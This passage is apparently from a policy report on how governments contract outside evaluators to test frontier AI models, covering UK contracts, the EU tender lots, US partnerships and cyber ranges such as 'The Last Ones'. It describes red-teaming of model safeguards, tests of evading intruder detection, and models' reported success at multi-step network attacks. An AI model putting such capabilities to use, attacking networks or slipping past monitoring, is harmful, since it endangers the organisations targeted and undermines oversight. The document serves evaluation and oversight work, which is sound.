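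The contracts with Faculty, Smarter Society and Capgemini totalled about £4.5 million, and all three ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the government's financial year. The shared date suggests that the budget calendar, rather than the research, determined their length. A supplier that starts in late December and has to finish by March will probably choose work it can do quickly. Governments that want evaluators to build something difficult should try to secure funding they can carry into the next financial year.

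### The planned framework

AISI has looked for a contracting route designed for its own needs. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (January 2025), an early notice to suppliers, described a framework for "Frontier AI Research Services" worth an estimated £19.5 million over three years. A framework sets terms with a group of suppliers in advance, so that the buyer can place individual orders later. This one would have used £6.5 million a year, about a tenth of AISI's average annual budget.

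DSIT wanted to hear from suppliers in nine areas:

- chemistry and biology
- cyber misuse
- red-teaming and safeguards
- criminal misuse
- persuasion and deception
- wider effects on society
- autonomous systems
- participants for surveys
- research on models that handle images and sound

It was not looking for firms that deploy, integrate or license AI, because government had many other ways to hire them. Leaving them out would have solved the problem of chatbot categories on the general list.

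The department said it might publish a formal tender notice on 1 May 2025, but did not commit to running the competition. It is unclear whether the framework ever opened. DSIT was still using the general list after that date, for research on cyber misuse and autonomous systems in July and for study participants in August, although the framework was meant to cover both. Officials may have postponed the framework, dropped it or set it up too late for those contracts. AISI would need to confirm what happened before the framework could be cited as a model.

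AISI also approached suppliers directly. DSIT's *AISI Industry Day* (2025) invited specialists to an event in east London that March. AISI wanted to meet people who could design evaluations, run studies with human participants, build cyber ranges and other infrastructure, get more out of models through further training, or develop safeguards. It selected attendees on evidence of expertise, and each company could send two people. DSIT said that attendance did not count as pre-qualification and that absence would not rule anyone out of later contracts, since an invitation-only event could otherwise give attendees an unfair advantage. The event let officials find out who could do the work before they wrote a specification.

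### Grants

The government uses a contract to buy work it has specified. A grant usually funds a question the researcher has proposed, and gives the government less control over what the research produces. Grants therefore suit problems that nobody yet knows how to specify, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability.

In March 2025 DSIT advertised the AISI Challenge Fund, which offered AI experts anywhere in the world £50,000 to £200,000 per project (DSIT, 2025). AISI published priority research areas but welcomed other ideas on safe and secure AI. AISI advertised the fund again in July, and DSIT closed applications on 1 August.

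At AISI's advertised pay, £200,000 would cover one senior technical post for about a year. A grant of that size can support a researcher or a small academic project, but not a cyber range or a large human study. It also doesn't help a minister who needs to know next week whether a new model is dangerous. The two notices appear on the same website as the contracts but do not name the winners. Each gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and end date, so at least one of those dates must be a placeholder.

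### The Rethink Priorities contract

The largest known AISI contract for evaluation research went to Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research non-profit. Only the Prolific contract, for study participants, has the same maximum value. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the work covers the risks posed by what models can do in a cyber attack and how far they can act on their own.

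The notice shows that 18 organisations submitted tenders, 13 of them small or medium-sized enterprises, and that officials scored the bids against published weights. Rethink Priorities UK is itself a small or medium-sized enterprise. The notice's section on procedure nevertheless uses the language of a direct award, in which other organisations have no chance to bid. It lists the procedure as "Award of a contract without prior publication of a call for competition" and gives the reason that the purchase "falls outside the scope of application of the regulations".

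The explanation one line further down is "RM6200 AI DPS Call-off". DSIT ran the competition among suppliers already on the list, so it did not publish a new call to the whole market. The form apparently had no option that fit this kind of purchase well, so officials chose the nearest one and explained the choice in a free-text box. They did the same for Prolific, where two companies had bid, and in DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024), a £150,000 contract that attracted 14 bids and went to Arcanum Information Security to look for weaknesses in AISI's own software. Counting every notice that contains "without prior publication" as an uncompeted award would therefore misclassify all three contracts.

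Officials gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20%, and social value (wider benefits such as jobs or training) 10%. DSIT did not publish its formula for price, but under a common one the cheapest bid gets all 20 marks and a bid twice as expensive gets 10. A bidder charging twice as much as the cheapest could then tie with it by scoring ten more marks for quality, if the two were equal on social value. This weighting seems about right for evaluation research, because a cheap cyber test that misses a dangerous ability reassures people and so is worse than no test. But it only works if the officials who read the bids can recognise good work.

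The 18 bids suggest that other governments with a few million pounds to spend can also attract real competition for this work, mostly from small organisations. The notice does not show how many of the 18 could have done the job well.

DSIT gave an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million. The extra £2.5 million might pay for an extension or for more work than DSIT first expected, but the notice records that the contract has no options and doesn't otherwise explain the difference. The figures therefore don't establish that AISI paid Rethink Priorities £5 million. The notice also gives no end date, so outsiders can't tell whether buying the work cost more or less than hiring people to do it.

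### How long the public waits

The table lists the contracts described above in order of award. All are for AISI except the National Physical Laboratory's. The last column shows the number of days from each contract's award, or from its signature where DSIT gave that date, to the notice that recorded it.

| Supplier | Task | Route | Value | Awarded or signed | Published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
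| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation and advice | Direct award | £195,434, later £293,151 | 15 January 2024 | 9 February 2024 | 25 |
| Faculty | Attacks on model safeguards | Call-off from the AI list | £298,630 | 16 October 2024 | 13 November 2024 | 28 |
| Smarter Society | Running the evaluation fund | Call-off from the AI list | £2.3 million | 21 October 2024 | 9 October 2025 | 353 |
| Arcanum | Security tests of AISI's software | Call-off from a cyber framework | £150,000 | 21 November 2024 | 21 November 2024 | 0 |
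| Capgemini | Broker for evaluation suppliers | Call-off from the AI list | £1.875 million | 19 December 2024 | 6 January 2025 | 18 |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy research | Call-off from the AI list | £2.5 million at first, £5 million in total | 1 July 2025 | 3 July 2025 | 2 |
| Prolific | Participants for human studies | Call-off from the AI list | £5 million | 21 August 2025 | 18 September 2025 | 28 |
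| RAND Europe | AI risks in infrastructure | Call-off from the AI list | £348,959 | 19 December 2025 | 29 January 2026 | 41 |
| National Physical Laboratory | Centre for AI Measurement | Direct award | £10.5 million | 21 January 2026 | 12 February 2026 | 22 |
| Avella Security | Security and programme support | Direct award | Not given in DSIT's summary | June 2026 | 22 June 2026 | Unknown |

The list leaves out DSIT's contracts for cyber ranges and for chemical and biological tests. Other purchases may be hard to find, because searching notice titles for "AI Security Institute" misses some contracts. The Prolific notice is titled "5000000", its value in pounds, and a notice from DSIT (2024) for biology tests is titled "235084".

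DSIT usually publishes contract notices within about a month, with a median delay of 25 days for the nine contracts with known dates, but the evaluation fund's notice appeared more than six months after the contract had ended. While the fund was operating, researchers and members of Parliament could not have learned from this notice who was distributing public money for AI tests. The delay also hid the arrangement from other governments while several were setting up their own institutes.

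Some of the dates are uncertain. RAND Europe's order form is dated 5 December 2025, which is the day bidding closed according to the notice and two weeks before the recorded award. One of those dates is probably an administrative entry. An error of two weeks could matter for several of the shorter delays in the table, but not for the 353-day delay.

The notices support the claim that the standing list is quick. Smarter Society began work 12 days after bidding closed, RAND Europe after 31, Capgemini after 37 and Faculty after 56. These figures exclude the time officials took to write the specification and the time suppliers took to respond to it, which may have been longer.

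### What the notices leave out

An award notice names the winning supplier and usually gives the contract's value, but it seldom lists what the supplier has to deliver. For that, readers need the order form, which DSIT sometimes attaches with parts redacted.

RAND Europe's contract is the most informative. It lists five deliverables between January and June 2026, from a project schedule to a finished set of monitoring tools, each with a due date and a linked payment. DSIT removed the payment amounts and RAND Europe's entire bid, so readers can see what AISI asked for but not what RAND Europe promised. For the Faculty contract of October 2024, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) names two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa, that do not appear in the notice. Subcontractors matter because they may see sensitive work and may have other clients whose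 interests conflict with AISI's.

DSIT redacted even the subject of a second Faculty order form, from December 2024. It also withheld the start and end dates under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for personal data, though it is hard to see why those dates would be personal data. The form does show how the parties split the cost of computing. Faculty paid up to a fixed limit, which DSIT also withheld, and the government reimbursed anything above it. This gave Faculty less reason to cut tests short, but it still had some reason to economise until it reached the limit.

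The notices also don't state who owns the results, and the two contracts whose terms are visible differ on this. Under RAND Europe's contract, the government owns everything. Under the December contract, AISI owns what Faculty develops, but Faculty may keep using it for ever if it tells AISI first and AISI has no reasonable objection. Faculty's terms are probably better for attracting specialists, who do not want to lose the right to reuse their own methods. They are riskier for secret test questions, which lose their value if a supplier reuses them with a developer, so AISI's right to object is essential.

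None of the notices in the table mentions publication rights either, so outsiders cannot tell whether Rethink Priorities, which has a much larger contract on riskier subjects, has more freedom to publish than RAND Europe. RAND Europe has to prepare one version of each output for the public and one for officials, and the government makes the final decision on whether to publish. This is normal for government research and often necessary when the subject is how to attack something, but it means that a contractor may not be free to announce an unwelcome finding.

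Most importantly, none of these notices shows whether the supplier would test a model before its release, use a version without safeguards, or work only with products that anyone can buy. Two contracts for "cyber evaluation" could differ completely on this point. A contractor can write and check the tests on a public model, while AISI's staff run them on an unreleased one. That would let AISI use outside expertise without asking a developer to trust another company, but the notices do not show how often AISI does this.

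## How other governments bring in outside evaluators

The UK hires outside evaluators through many separate contracts, while the European Commission has bought a similar range of work through a single tender. The United States relies more on partners it does not appear to pay. Singapore and Canada mostly use outside experts for work other than testing frontier models. These choices affect who controls a test and who sees the results.

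### The EU's tender

The European Commission needs evaluations to enforce the law as well as to inform policy. The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and the Commission can test a model to check that its developer is complying. The Commission could therefore use a contractor's test results as evidence against a developer.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules with fewer specialists than the UK has. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The EU figures come from Henna Virkkunen, a senior commissioner, in her answer to a member of the European Parliament who had asked, following news about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

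In 2025 the Commission sought contractors to help, through a tender worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The official notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, divides the work into six lots, so an organisation can bid for one area without covering the others. SamuelK, who works for a company that advises bidders, gave a value for each lot in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025). These values add up to the official total, but they predate the awards, so the winners may have signed for less.

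FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the team that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) does the same for the lot on sociotechnical risks, which include discrimination and threats to free speech.

| Lot | Subject | Value before award | Organisations named by the two winners |
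|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN weapons | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber attacks | €2 million | None |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million | None |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor for red-teaming |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
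| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | None |

Anyone who needs the lead contractors for lots 2, 3, 4 and 6 should check the Commission's award notices.

The five risk lots follow roughly the same steps. The contractor and the AI Office hold workshops to agree on how a model might contribute to harm, which scenarios to test and what score should cause alarm. The contractor then builds new tests and fits existing public ones into the same framework. It also writes a standard procedure and a report template so the Commission can assess different models in the same way. This consistency matters more in the EU than in the UK, because a developer facing a penalty will look for any difference between how the Commission tested its model and a competitor's.

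Contractors also brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and ways to draw out more of a model's capabilities. For harder questions, the Commission can order extra work such as red-teaming or a human uplift study. This resembles the UK's call-offs, except that the supplier is already in place, so the Commission doesn't have to run another competition when a worrying model appears. But it has less chance to pick the best supplier at the time.

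The workshops give contractors a say in decisions that a government has good reason to keep for itself. In the CBRN lot, the contractors help decide which attackers to worry about and how much help from a model is too much. The AI Office takes part and can disagree, but its staff have to know enough to do so. Its safety unit has over 40 people, or about seven for each lot. That is a much better ratio than AISI had in early 2024, when it had about one researcher per partner, even though many of the 40 presumably work on other enforcement tasks.

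Lot 6 covers software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing models that act as agents, for example by using a browser or an operating system. The lot's €1.08 million would pay for roughly two AISI engineers at the middle of the pay scale for three years (at about €1.15 to the pound), with nothing left for cloud computing. The contractor would be wise to adapt existing software, perhaps AISI's Inspect, rather than build its own.

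#### How far the money goes

FAR.AI's contract lasts three years, and Technopolis Group's runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. If the other lots also last three years, the whole tender will cost about £2.6 million a year, close to the budget of the small pilot programme costed earlier. However, the EU is paying for six areas of work and already has its own staff.

The CBRN lot comes to about €600,000 (£520,000) a year for six organisations. That is enough for workshops, a set of written tests and some red-teaming, but human studies would use it up quickly. At the hourly cost calculated for AISI's Prolific contract, the participants for one average-sized AISI uplift study would cost about £53,000, a tenth of the lot's annual budget, excluding laboratory and analysis costs.

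The EU's lots on cyber attacks and loss of control are similar in value to a British contract on similar subjects. The lots are worth €3.8 million together, about £3.3 million, while AISI's contract with Rethink Priorities UK is worth £2.5 million to £5 million. The EU and the UK differ more in what they spend on their own staff and computing.

#### Who wins, and who else they work for

SamuelK complained that the usual consultancies kept winning EU contracts on AI because they understood the paperwork, while AI safety organisations did not apply. He thought an organisation with fewer than 15 people would need a partner, and that every bidder would need at least one substantial past project. The CBRN result suggests that specialists can win if they bid together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends consortia and subcontracting, because one organisation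 rarely has all the expertise an audit needs. Technopolis Group is closer to the consultancies SamuelK had in mind, and had previously helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for developers. It also brought in research organisations and academics.

The field is still small. SecureBio (2026) described the EU work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI in the United States. Hiring the same specialist makes it easier for two governments to compare results. But if SecureBio overlooks a route to a dangerous pathogen, both governments may overlook it too, and their agreement will seem to be stronger evidence of safety than it is.

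The tender notice contains no conflict-of-interest rules for bidders. Any such rules would be in the detailed tender documents or in general EU procurement law, which lets the Commission reject a bidder whose other interests could affect its work. The Commission bars members of its scientific panel, a separate group of individual experts who advise on AI, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one during their term. Applying the same rule to contractors would make them more independent, but it would exclude many of the firms that know the subject best, because developers hire them too.

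The EU process was also slow. The tender was already open on 20 July 2025, but Technopolis Group didn't hold its first project meeting with the Commission until January 2026, more than five months later. By then, the EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August. The UK's published call-offs began between 12 and 56 days after bidding closed. The EU period is counted from a date when bidding was still open, so the two aren't directly comparable, but a government with a summit in eight weeks could not use the EU's route. The slower process did give the Commission three-year contracts, while several of AISI's early suppliers had to finish within months.

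### The United States' partners

CAISI has a small budget, so it has good reason to seek free help. It does pay for some evaluations, including through the SecureBio award, although the size of that award is unclear. It also tests models under agreements with their developers. NIST (2024) announced the first of these, with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI's other arrangements with outside bodies depend on companies volunteering, members covering their own costs, or other agencies lending staff.

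#### Scale AI

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. Scale labels data for AI developers. According to FedScoop, Scale's research arm would develop the criteria jointly with the institute. Developers could volunteer a model, have it tested once and choose whether to share the results with AI safety institutes around the world.

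A small institute can help set the standard and leave the testing to a private company, so more developers can have their models assessed than the institute could handle itself. A developer can also avoid repeating the same test for several governments.

Developers choose whether to take part and whether to share what Scale finds. If ten companies had their models tested and only the three with the best results shared them, the institute would get a misleading impression of the industry, even though the three reports were accurate. It could reduce this problem by requiring developers to agree, before testing starts, to share their results, but that would probably deter some from taking part.

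It is unclear who pays for the tests. Scale has a reason to keep developers happy if they pay it, and a reason to do as little as possible if nobody does. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that the developer controls the terms whether it pays an evaluator or only agrees to be tested. If the developer doesn't pay, there is no direct conflict of interest, but it can still restrict what the evaluator reports.

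Scale's independence became harder to defend in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of the company for about $14 billion. Meta develops frontier models, so Scale would be assessing the products of its largest shareholder and of that shareholder's competitors. Even if the evaluators behaved properly, a rival of Meta might not want to give them an unreleased model.

It is also unclear whether the arrangement is still in force. The institute became CAISI that same month, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. When Scale AI announced the American agreement, it hoped to set up similar programmes with other countries' institutes, and in October 2025 it announced a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's (Scale AI, 2025). This suggests that Scale still wanted this kind of work, but it doesn't show that CAISI was still using the American arrangement. A government that wants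 to cite that arrangement as a working model should ask CAISI how many models Scale has tested under it.

#### The consortium

In February 2024 NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 organisations to work on AI safety. Its members, which included developers, universities and non-profits, joined through cooperative research agreements. Under American law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement but cannot pay its non-federal partners, so members cover their own costs.

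A consortium like this can help write guidance and compare methods, and it gives a small agency access to far more experts than it could hire. It is poorly suited to testing a particular model at short notice, because no member has a contract to do so. Relying on unpaid work also favours organisations that can spare staff, which the largest developers can do more easily than a small non-profit. Developers may then have considerable influence over the methods that governments later use to test their models.

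The EU has a similar forum alongside its paid contractors. The European Commission describes a network of evaluation experts from research, industry and public bodies, which grew out of a workshop with more than 70 organisations. The network is working on better methods for testing general-purpose models, so the Commission can hear a wide range of views through it while paying a smaller group to build the tests.

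#### The national security task force

In November 2024, the institute set up a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to bring other parts of the American government into testing. AI CERTs reports that its members include the defence and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department's laboratories. It also reports that their specialists look for cyber, biological and infrastructure threats and increasingly use classified scenarios. These details need confirmation from an official source.

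Help from other agencies is probably the American institute's most valuable resource that money could not easily buy. The national laboratories employ people who know how nuclear weapons work, expertise that a commercial testing firm cannot hire on the open market. Universities and companies run most of these laboratories under long-term government contracts, so the staff already have security clearances and secure places to work. The European Commission has no nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has to rely on contractors or ask member states for help with the nuclear part of its CBRN lot.

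CAISI doesn't control how the task force's members spend their time, which is the weakness of this arrangement. A laboratory with an urgent job for the Energy Department may put that ahead of testing a new AI model, and nobody can sue it for missing a deadline. The agencies presumably use their own staff and budgets, which would make the total cost of American testing higher than CAISI's budget alone would indicate.

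Both the consortium and the task force predate the institute's change of name and leadership, so their current membership and work need checking with CAISI. Congress may also change how the US uses outside evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe 2026 federal proposals for CAISI or its parent department to license private organisations to assess frontier developers.

### Singapore and Canada

Singapore's best-known arrangement with outside testers covers finished applications. In 2025 its AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology regulator ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations that were using generative AI. A hospital using a model to summarise medical records, for example, needs to know whether the summaries leave out a diagnosis, rather than whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

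An application test can use a released model with its ordinary safeguards, so the testing firm needs the hospital's cooperation but usually not the developer's. This makes the scheme much easier to start than a programme for frontier models. The scheme also helps create a market of testing firms, some of which might later take on more sensitive work. The pilot's organisers concluded that existing test data often didn't suit a particular application, that testers should examine a system's intermediate steps as well as its final answers, and that using one model to grade another requires skill and caution. These findings are also useful to frontier evaluators, but a country that copied only the Singapore scheme would learn very little about what the next frontier model can do.

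Canada has put much of its effort into research. In 2024 it announced C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The research organisation CIFAR supports projects that researchers propose, and the National Research Council carries out projects on the government's priorities. The British equivalent is AISI's Challenge Fund, which has similar strengths and weaknesses.

Funding AI safety research makes sense for Canada, which has strong universities but few promises of early access from developers. The research builds knowledge that a testing programme would need later, but it does not give ministers regular test results, so its budget should not count as a budget for frontier evaluation.

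### Who pays, chooses, tests, owns and publishes

The table compares the arrangements on five questions. It leaves out the American consortium, which has no contracts for testing particular models. "Unclear" marks a point a government should clarify with the organisers before copying the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who runs the model | Who owns the tests | Who may publish |
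|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK contracts | Government | Government | AISI; contractors' share unclear | Varies by contract | Government decides under RAND Europe's contract; otherwise unclear |
| EU tender | Commission | Commission | Contractors, for at least some tests | Ownership unclear; new tests stay private to the Commission | Unclear |
| CAISI and SecureBio | US government | US government | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
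| US institute and Scale AI | Unclear | Institute authorises Scale; developers choose whether to use it | Scale, when a developer volunteers | Unclear; both help write the criteria | Developers decide whether institutes see results |
| US task force | Presumably each agency | Government | Government specialists | Presumably government | Presumably government |
| Singapore pilot | Unclear | Organisers pair testers with users of AI | Testers and users of AI | Unclear | Organisers published general lessons |
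| Canadian research | Government | CIFAR and the National Research Council | Researchers, if a project needs one | Depends on the funding terms | Usually the researchers |

Because the UK and the EU fund tests with public money, they have the right to decide what a test covers, even when the answer might embarrass a developer, but they are limited to what they can afford. Brundage and colleagues argue for a private auditing industry partly because governments may lack the expertise, capacity and agility to do everything themselves. The Commission's tender partly supports this argument, since it went to outside specialists and still took months. But a private evaluator is of little use to a government that can't see its results. The Scale AI arrangement would be considerably stronger if the institute automatically received every result, whoever paid for the test.

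When the government chooses the evaluator, a developer can't choose a lenient one. The UK and the EU both have this protection on paper. It works less well where only two or three organisations can do the job, because refusing one may mean going without the test. In the American arrangement, the institute chose Scale, but a developer that disliked Scale could decline to take part.

Running the model is probably the most important of the five questions, but it is the one with the least public information. FAR.AI's work for the EU includes assessing frontier models and red-teaming, so its staff or its partners' staff will presumably use some of those models directly. It is unclear whether they will get unreleased versions or ones without safeguards. An EU regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets rules for how developers must give the Commission access and how the Commission selects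 independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Winning the tender does not necessarily make a contractor one of those experts. A contractor could build a test that the Commission's own staff then run, as can also happen in the UK.

Ownership of the tests matters most when a government wants to change supplier. The EU's new tests are "private to the Commission", which should stop a contractor from selling them to a developer but does not necessarily mean the Commission owns them. If the Commission can read the questions but has no right to modify them or pass them to another firm, it may have to keep hiring the firm that wrote them.

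A government may need to keep a biological test secret, but a contractor that can never publish can't warn anyone if officials suppress its findings. The EU notice does not cover publication rights. Canadian researchers probably have the most freedom to publish, largely because they are the least likely to be handling a secret test or an unreleased model. For dangerous tests, a reasonable compromise would be to give the government a fixed period to remove sensitive details, then let the contractor publish its overall conclusion. None of the published terms for the arrangements compared here include such a deadline.

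## Specifying the work and checking what is delivered

Once a government has chosen a supplier, it has to state exactly what it wants and check what arrives. A mistake at either step can make a model appear safe when it failed only because the test was broken. Readers can use DSIT's notices and AISI's publications to follow one purchase, a simulated company network for testing cyber attacks, most of the way from the specification to the published scores.

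### Why AISI wanted more than puzzles

AISI's early automated cyber tests were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model looks for a hidden string of text. In a talk for the institute, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why it was moving on to cyber ranges.

Puzzles are easy to mark, and public ones already have a human baseline because hundreds of people have competed on them. Competitors often post their solutions online, though, so a model may have been trained on them. AISI commissioned its own puzzles before it adapted any public ones, because it thought it knew better than other puzzle writers which risks it wanted to test. But puzzles built to order often imitate the public ones and share their weaknesses.

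Most puzzles run on Linux servers, while companies also use Windows and factories use specialised control systems. The network is usually a handful of machines that can all reach one another, so a quick scan shows the whole layout. An attacker inside a real company has to explore, follow false leads and turn back. Human players find that boring, so puzzle writers leave it out, even though it may be where an AI agent gains or loses the most time. Finding the string also doesn't show whether the model could have got the data out of the network, and pass-or-fail marking gives a near miss the same score as a hopeless attempt. Very few puzzles include the monitoring software that defenders use to spot intruders. Ghanem said the ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing he would want to check.

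AISI found existing ranges unsuitable. Companies had built many of them to train people or test older kinds of AI, and these gave the attacker too few choices. Ghanem suspected that good ranges were scarce because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks.

AISI also kept buying puzzles. Contracts Finder (2025) lists a £545,000 contract, running from December 2024 to September 2025, for new ones. Puzzles are still useful because each isolates one skill. When a model stalls halfway through a range, evaluators can use its puzzle scores to help judge whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task.

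### What the specification required

DSIT awarded the £999,600 contract for the company network on 10 January 2025. DSIT (2025) recorded the supplier as "SpecOpsInc" of Seattle, which appears to be the American security firm SpecterOps, so a search for the firm's usual name would miss the contract. The supplier had 49 days, from 13 March to 30 April, to design a network, build attacks on it and test how well people could carry them out, at about £20,400 a day. It may have adapted scenarios it already had.

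DSIT wanted a range that worked with Inspect, AISI's testing software. Without that condition, a supplier could have delivered a range that ran only on its own platform, and AISI would have needed the supplier's help, and perhaps its servers, every time it tested an unreleased model. Compatibility also lets AISI swap one model for another while keeping everything else the same. But compatibility should be defined, so that a supplier knows which servers the range has to run on and how many copies have to run at once. Ghanem explained that Inspect's ready-made support suited simple networks, so AISI was running its ranges as virtual machines on its own powerful servers.

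The specification covered tasks for a model with scaffolding but did not include building the AI agent. If the supplier had built both the tasks and the agent, it could have tuned the agent to them, and a high score might have reflected the agent more than the model. AISI could not then have compared the score fairly with those from another supplier's range.

Each task had to come with a working solution. In a network of many machines, one wrong password or firewall rule can make the twelfth step impossible, so every model stops at step eleven and the results seem to show a limit on AI ability. The buyer's staff can rule out such faults by running the solution from start to finish, and can repeat the check whenever someone changes the network. The solution proves only that one route works, so there may still be a shortcut that lets a model skip the hard part.

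SpecterOps was not allowed to try the tasks on any model with logging. If a supplier tries a new task on a leading chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot may keep the conversation and later train its next model on it. A strict reading of the ban would also stop engineers from using an ordinary AI coding assistant to write the range, so a buyer should say whether the ban covers that. Because the supplier can't check the difficulty of its tasks on the best models, the buyer has to do so after delivery.

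An automated grader had to give details of the model's success, not only a verdict. AISI sometimes runs hundreds or thousands of attempts, far more than its staff could read, and detailed marks show where models get stuck. They also let other researchers reuse the results. Finally, DSIT asked for human baselines and an estimate of the expertise each task requires, so that AISI could say whether a student could have done the same or only an experienced specialist.

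Some contracts require more explanation. For a set of tests called "Accessible Cyber Attacks", DSIT (2024) required the supplier to justify its claim that the tests were robust and covered the subject fully. This clause is useful because a list of tests doesn't show what the supplier left out. The buyer still needs someone who can judge whether the justification is sound and not just confident.

### Paying for each scenario

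A month before the SpecterOps award, DSIT gave Hack The Box, a company known for its hacking exercises, a £590,500 contract for ranges that imitate critical national infrastructure. DSIT (2025) set almost word for word the same technical requirements as it did for SpecterOps, but this time it also published the main terms.

Under DSIT's *Order Form* (2024), Hack The Box sends an invoice after the set-up phase and another after each scenario, and DSIT approves payment once the scenario is successfully completed. Missing two agreed deliverables or milestones in a month counts as a critical failure. Hack The Box also had to sign a letter on the security of the work.

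Paying by scenario suits a buyer that is unsure what it will get. If the first scenario is poor, officials can withhold payment and explain what was wrong before the supplier builds the rest. The arrangement depends on what "successful completion" means, which DSIT did not define on the form. DSIT also signed the form with the template text "[Insert £value]" still in place of the limit on deductions for poor service.

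Two other details don't match. The order form ends the contract on 31 March 2025, while the notice gives 30 June. The form also estimates first-year charges of £754,166.25, which is more than the £708,600 reached by adding 20% VAT to £590,500. DSIT may have changed the scope or the timetable after signing, so anyone using this contract as a price guide would need to know which figures DSIT finally applied.

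### Who built which range

AISI has published results from two ranges. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network, and "Cooling Tower" involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The public evidence supports only one of the two apparent matches between ranges and companies, which are "The Last Ones" with SpecterOps and "Cooling Tower" with Hack The Box.

On SpecterOps' sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks the firm for designing and building "the cyber ranges" behind AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, without naming them. "The Last Ones" closely fits the £999,600 contract for an enterprise network, so SpecterOps probably built it with that money. The plural "ranges" suggests that the firm worked on "Cooling Tower" too. No public statement connects Hack The Box with "Cooling Tower" or with any published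 result, and AISI would have to confirm what became of the infrastructure scenarios.

### What "The Last Ones" measures

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, as if someone had already clicked on a malicious link. Its goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model has to map the network, break into machines, steal passwords and move from one section to the next.

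The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The grader gives credit for each milestone. In the original tests, the model worked through a standard agent with a common set of hacking tools. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that developers use to measure and price a model's work. A model can't process that much text at once, so the software condensed earlier parts during the run.

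AISI estimates that a human expert would take 20 hours to complete the whole attack, but it hasn't said how many people have been timed doing so. The difference between estimated and measured times matters to a buyer that has paid for human baselines. In AISI's collection of shorter cyber tasks, just over a third have measured expert times, and the rest rely on expert judgement.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the result is weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. Testers could have answered that question with a range that let them start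 the model partway through.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint of the same model. The last column of the table is calculated from AISI's counts.

| Model | Range | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
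| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

AISI's July comparison of open models used "The Last Ones" again but reported the average number of steps completed, not the number of complete attacks. The strongest open model, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have had other tests. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security firm Irregular, reported that OpenAI's model had a 100% success rate on the firm's own network-attack challenges but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular's challenges differ from AISI's ranges, so the 100% can't be compared with Mythos Preview's 6 out of 10.

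### How many runs to budget for

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a success rate when there are few attempts. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* runs, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

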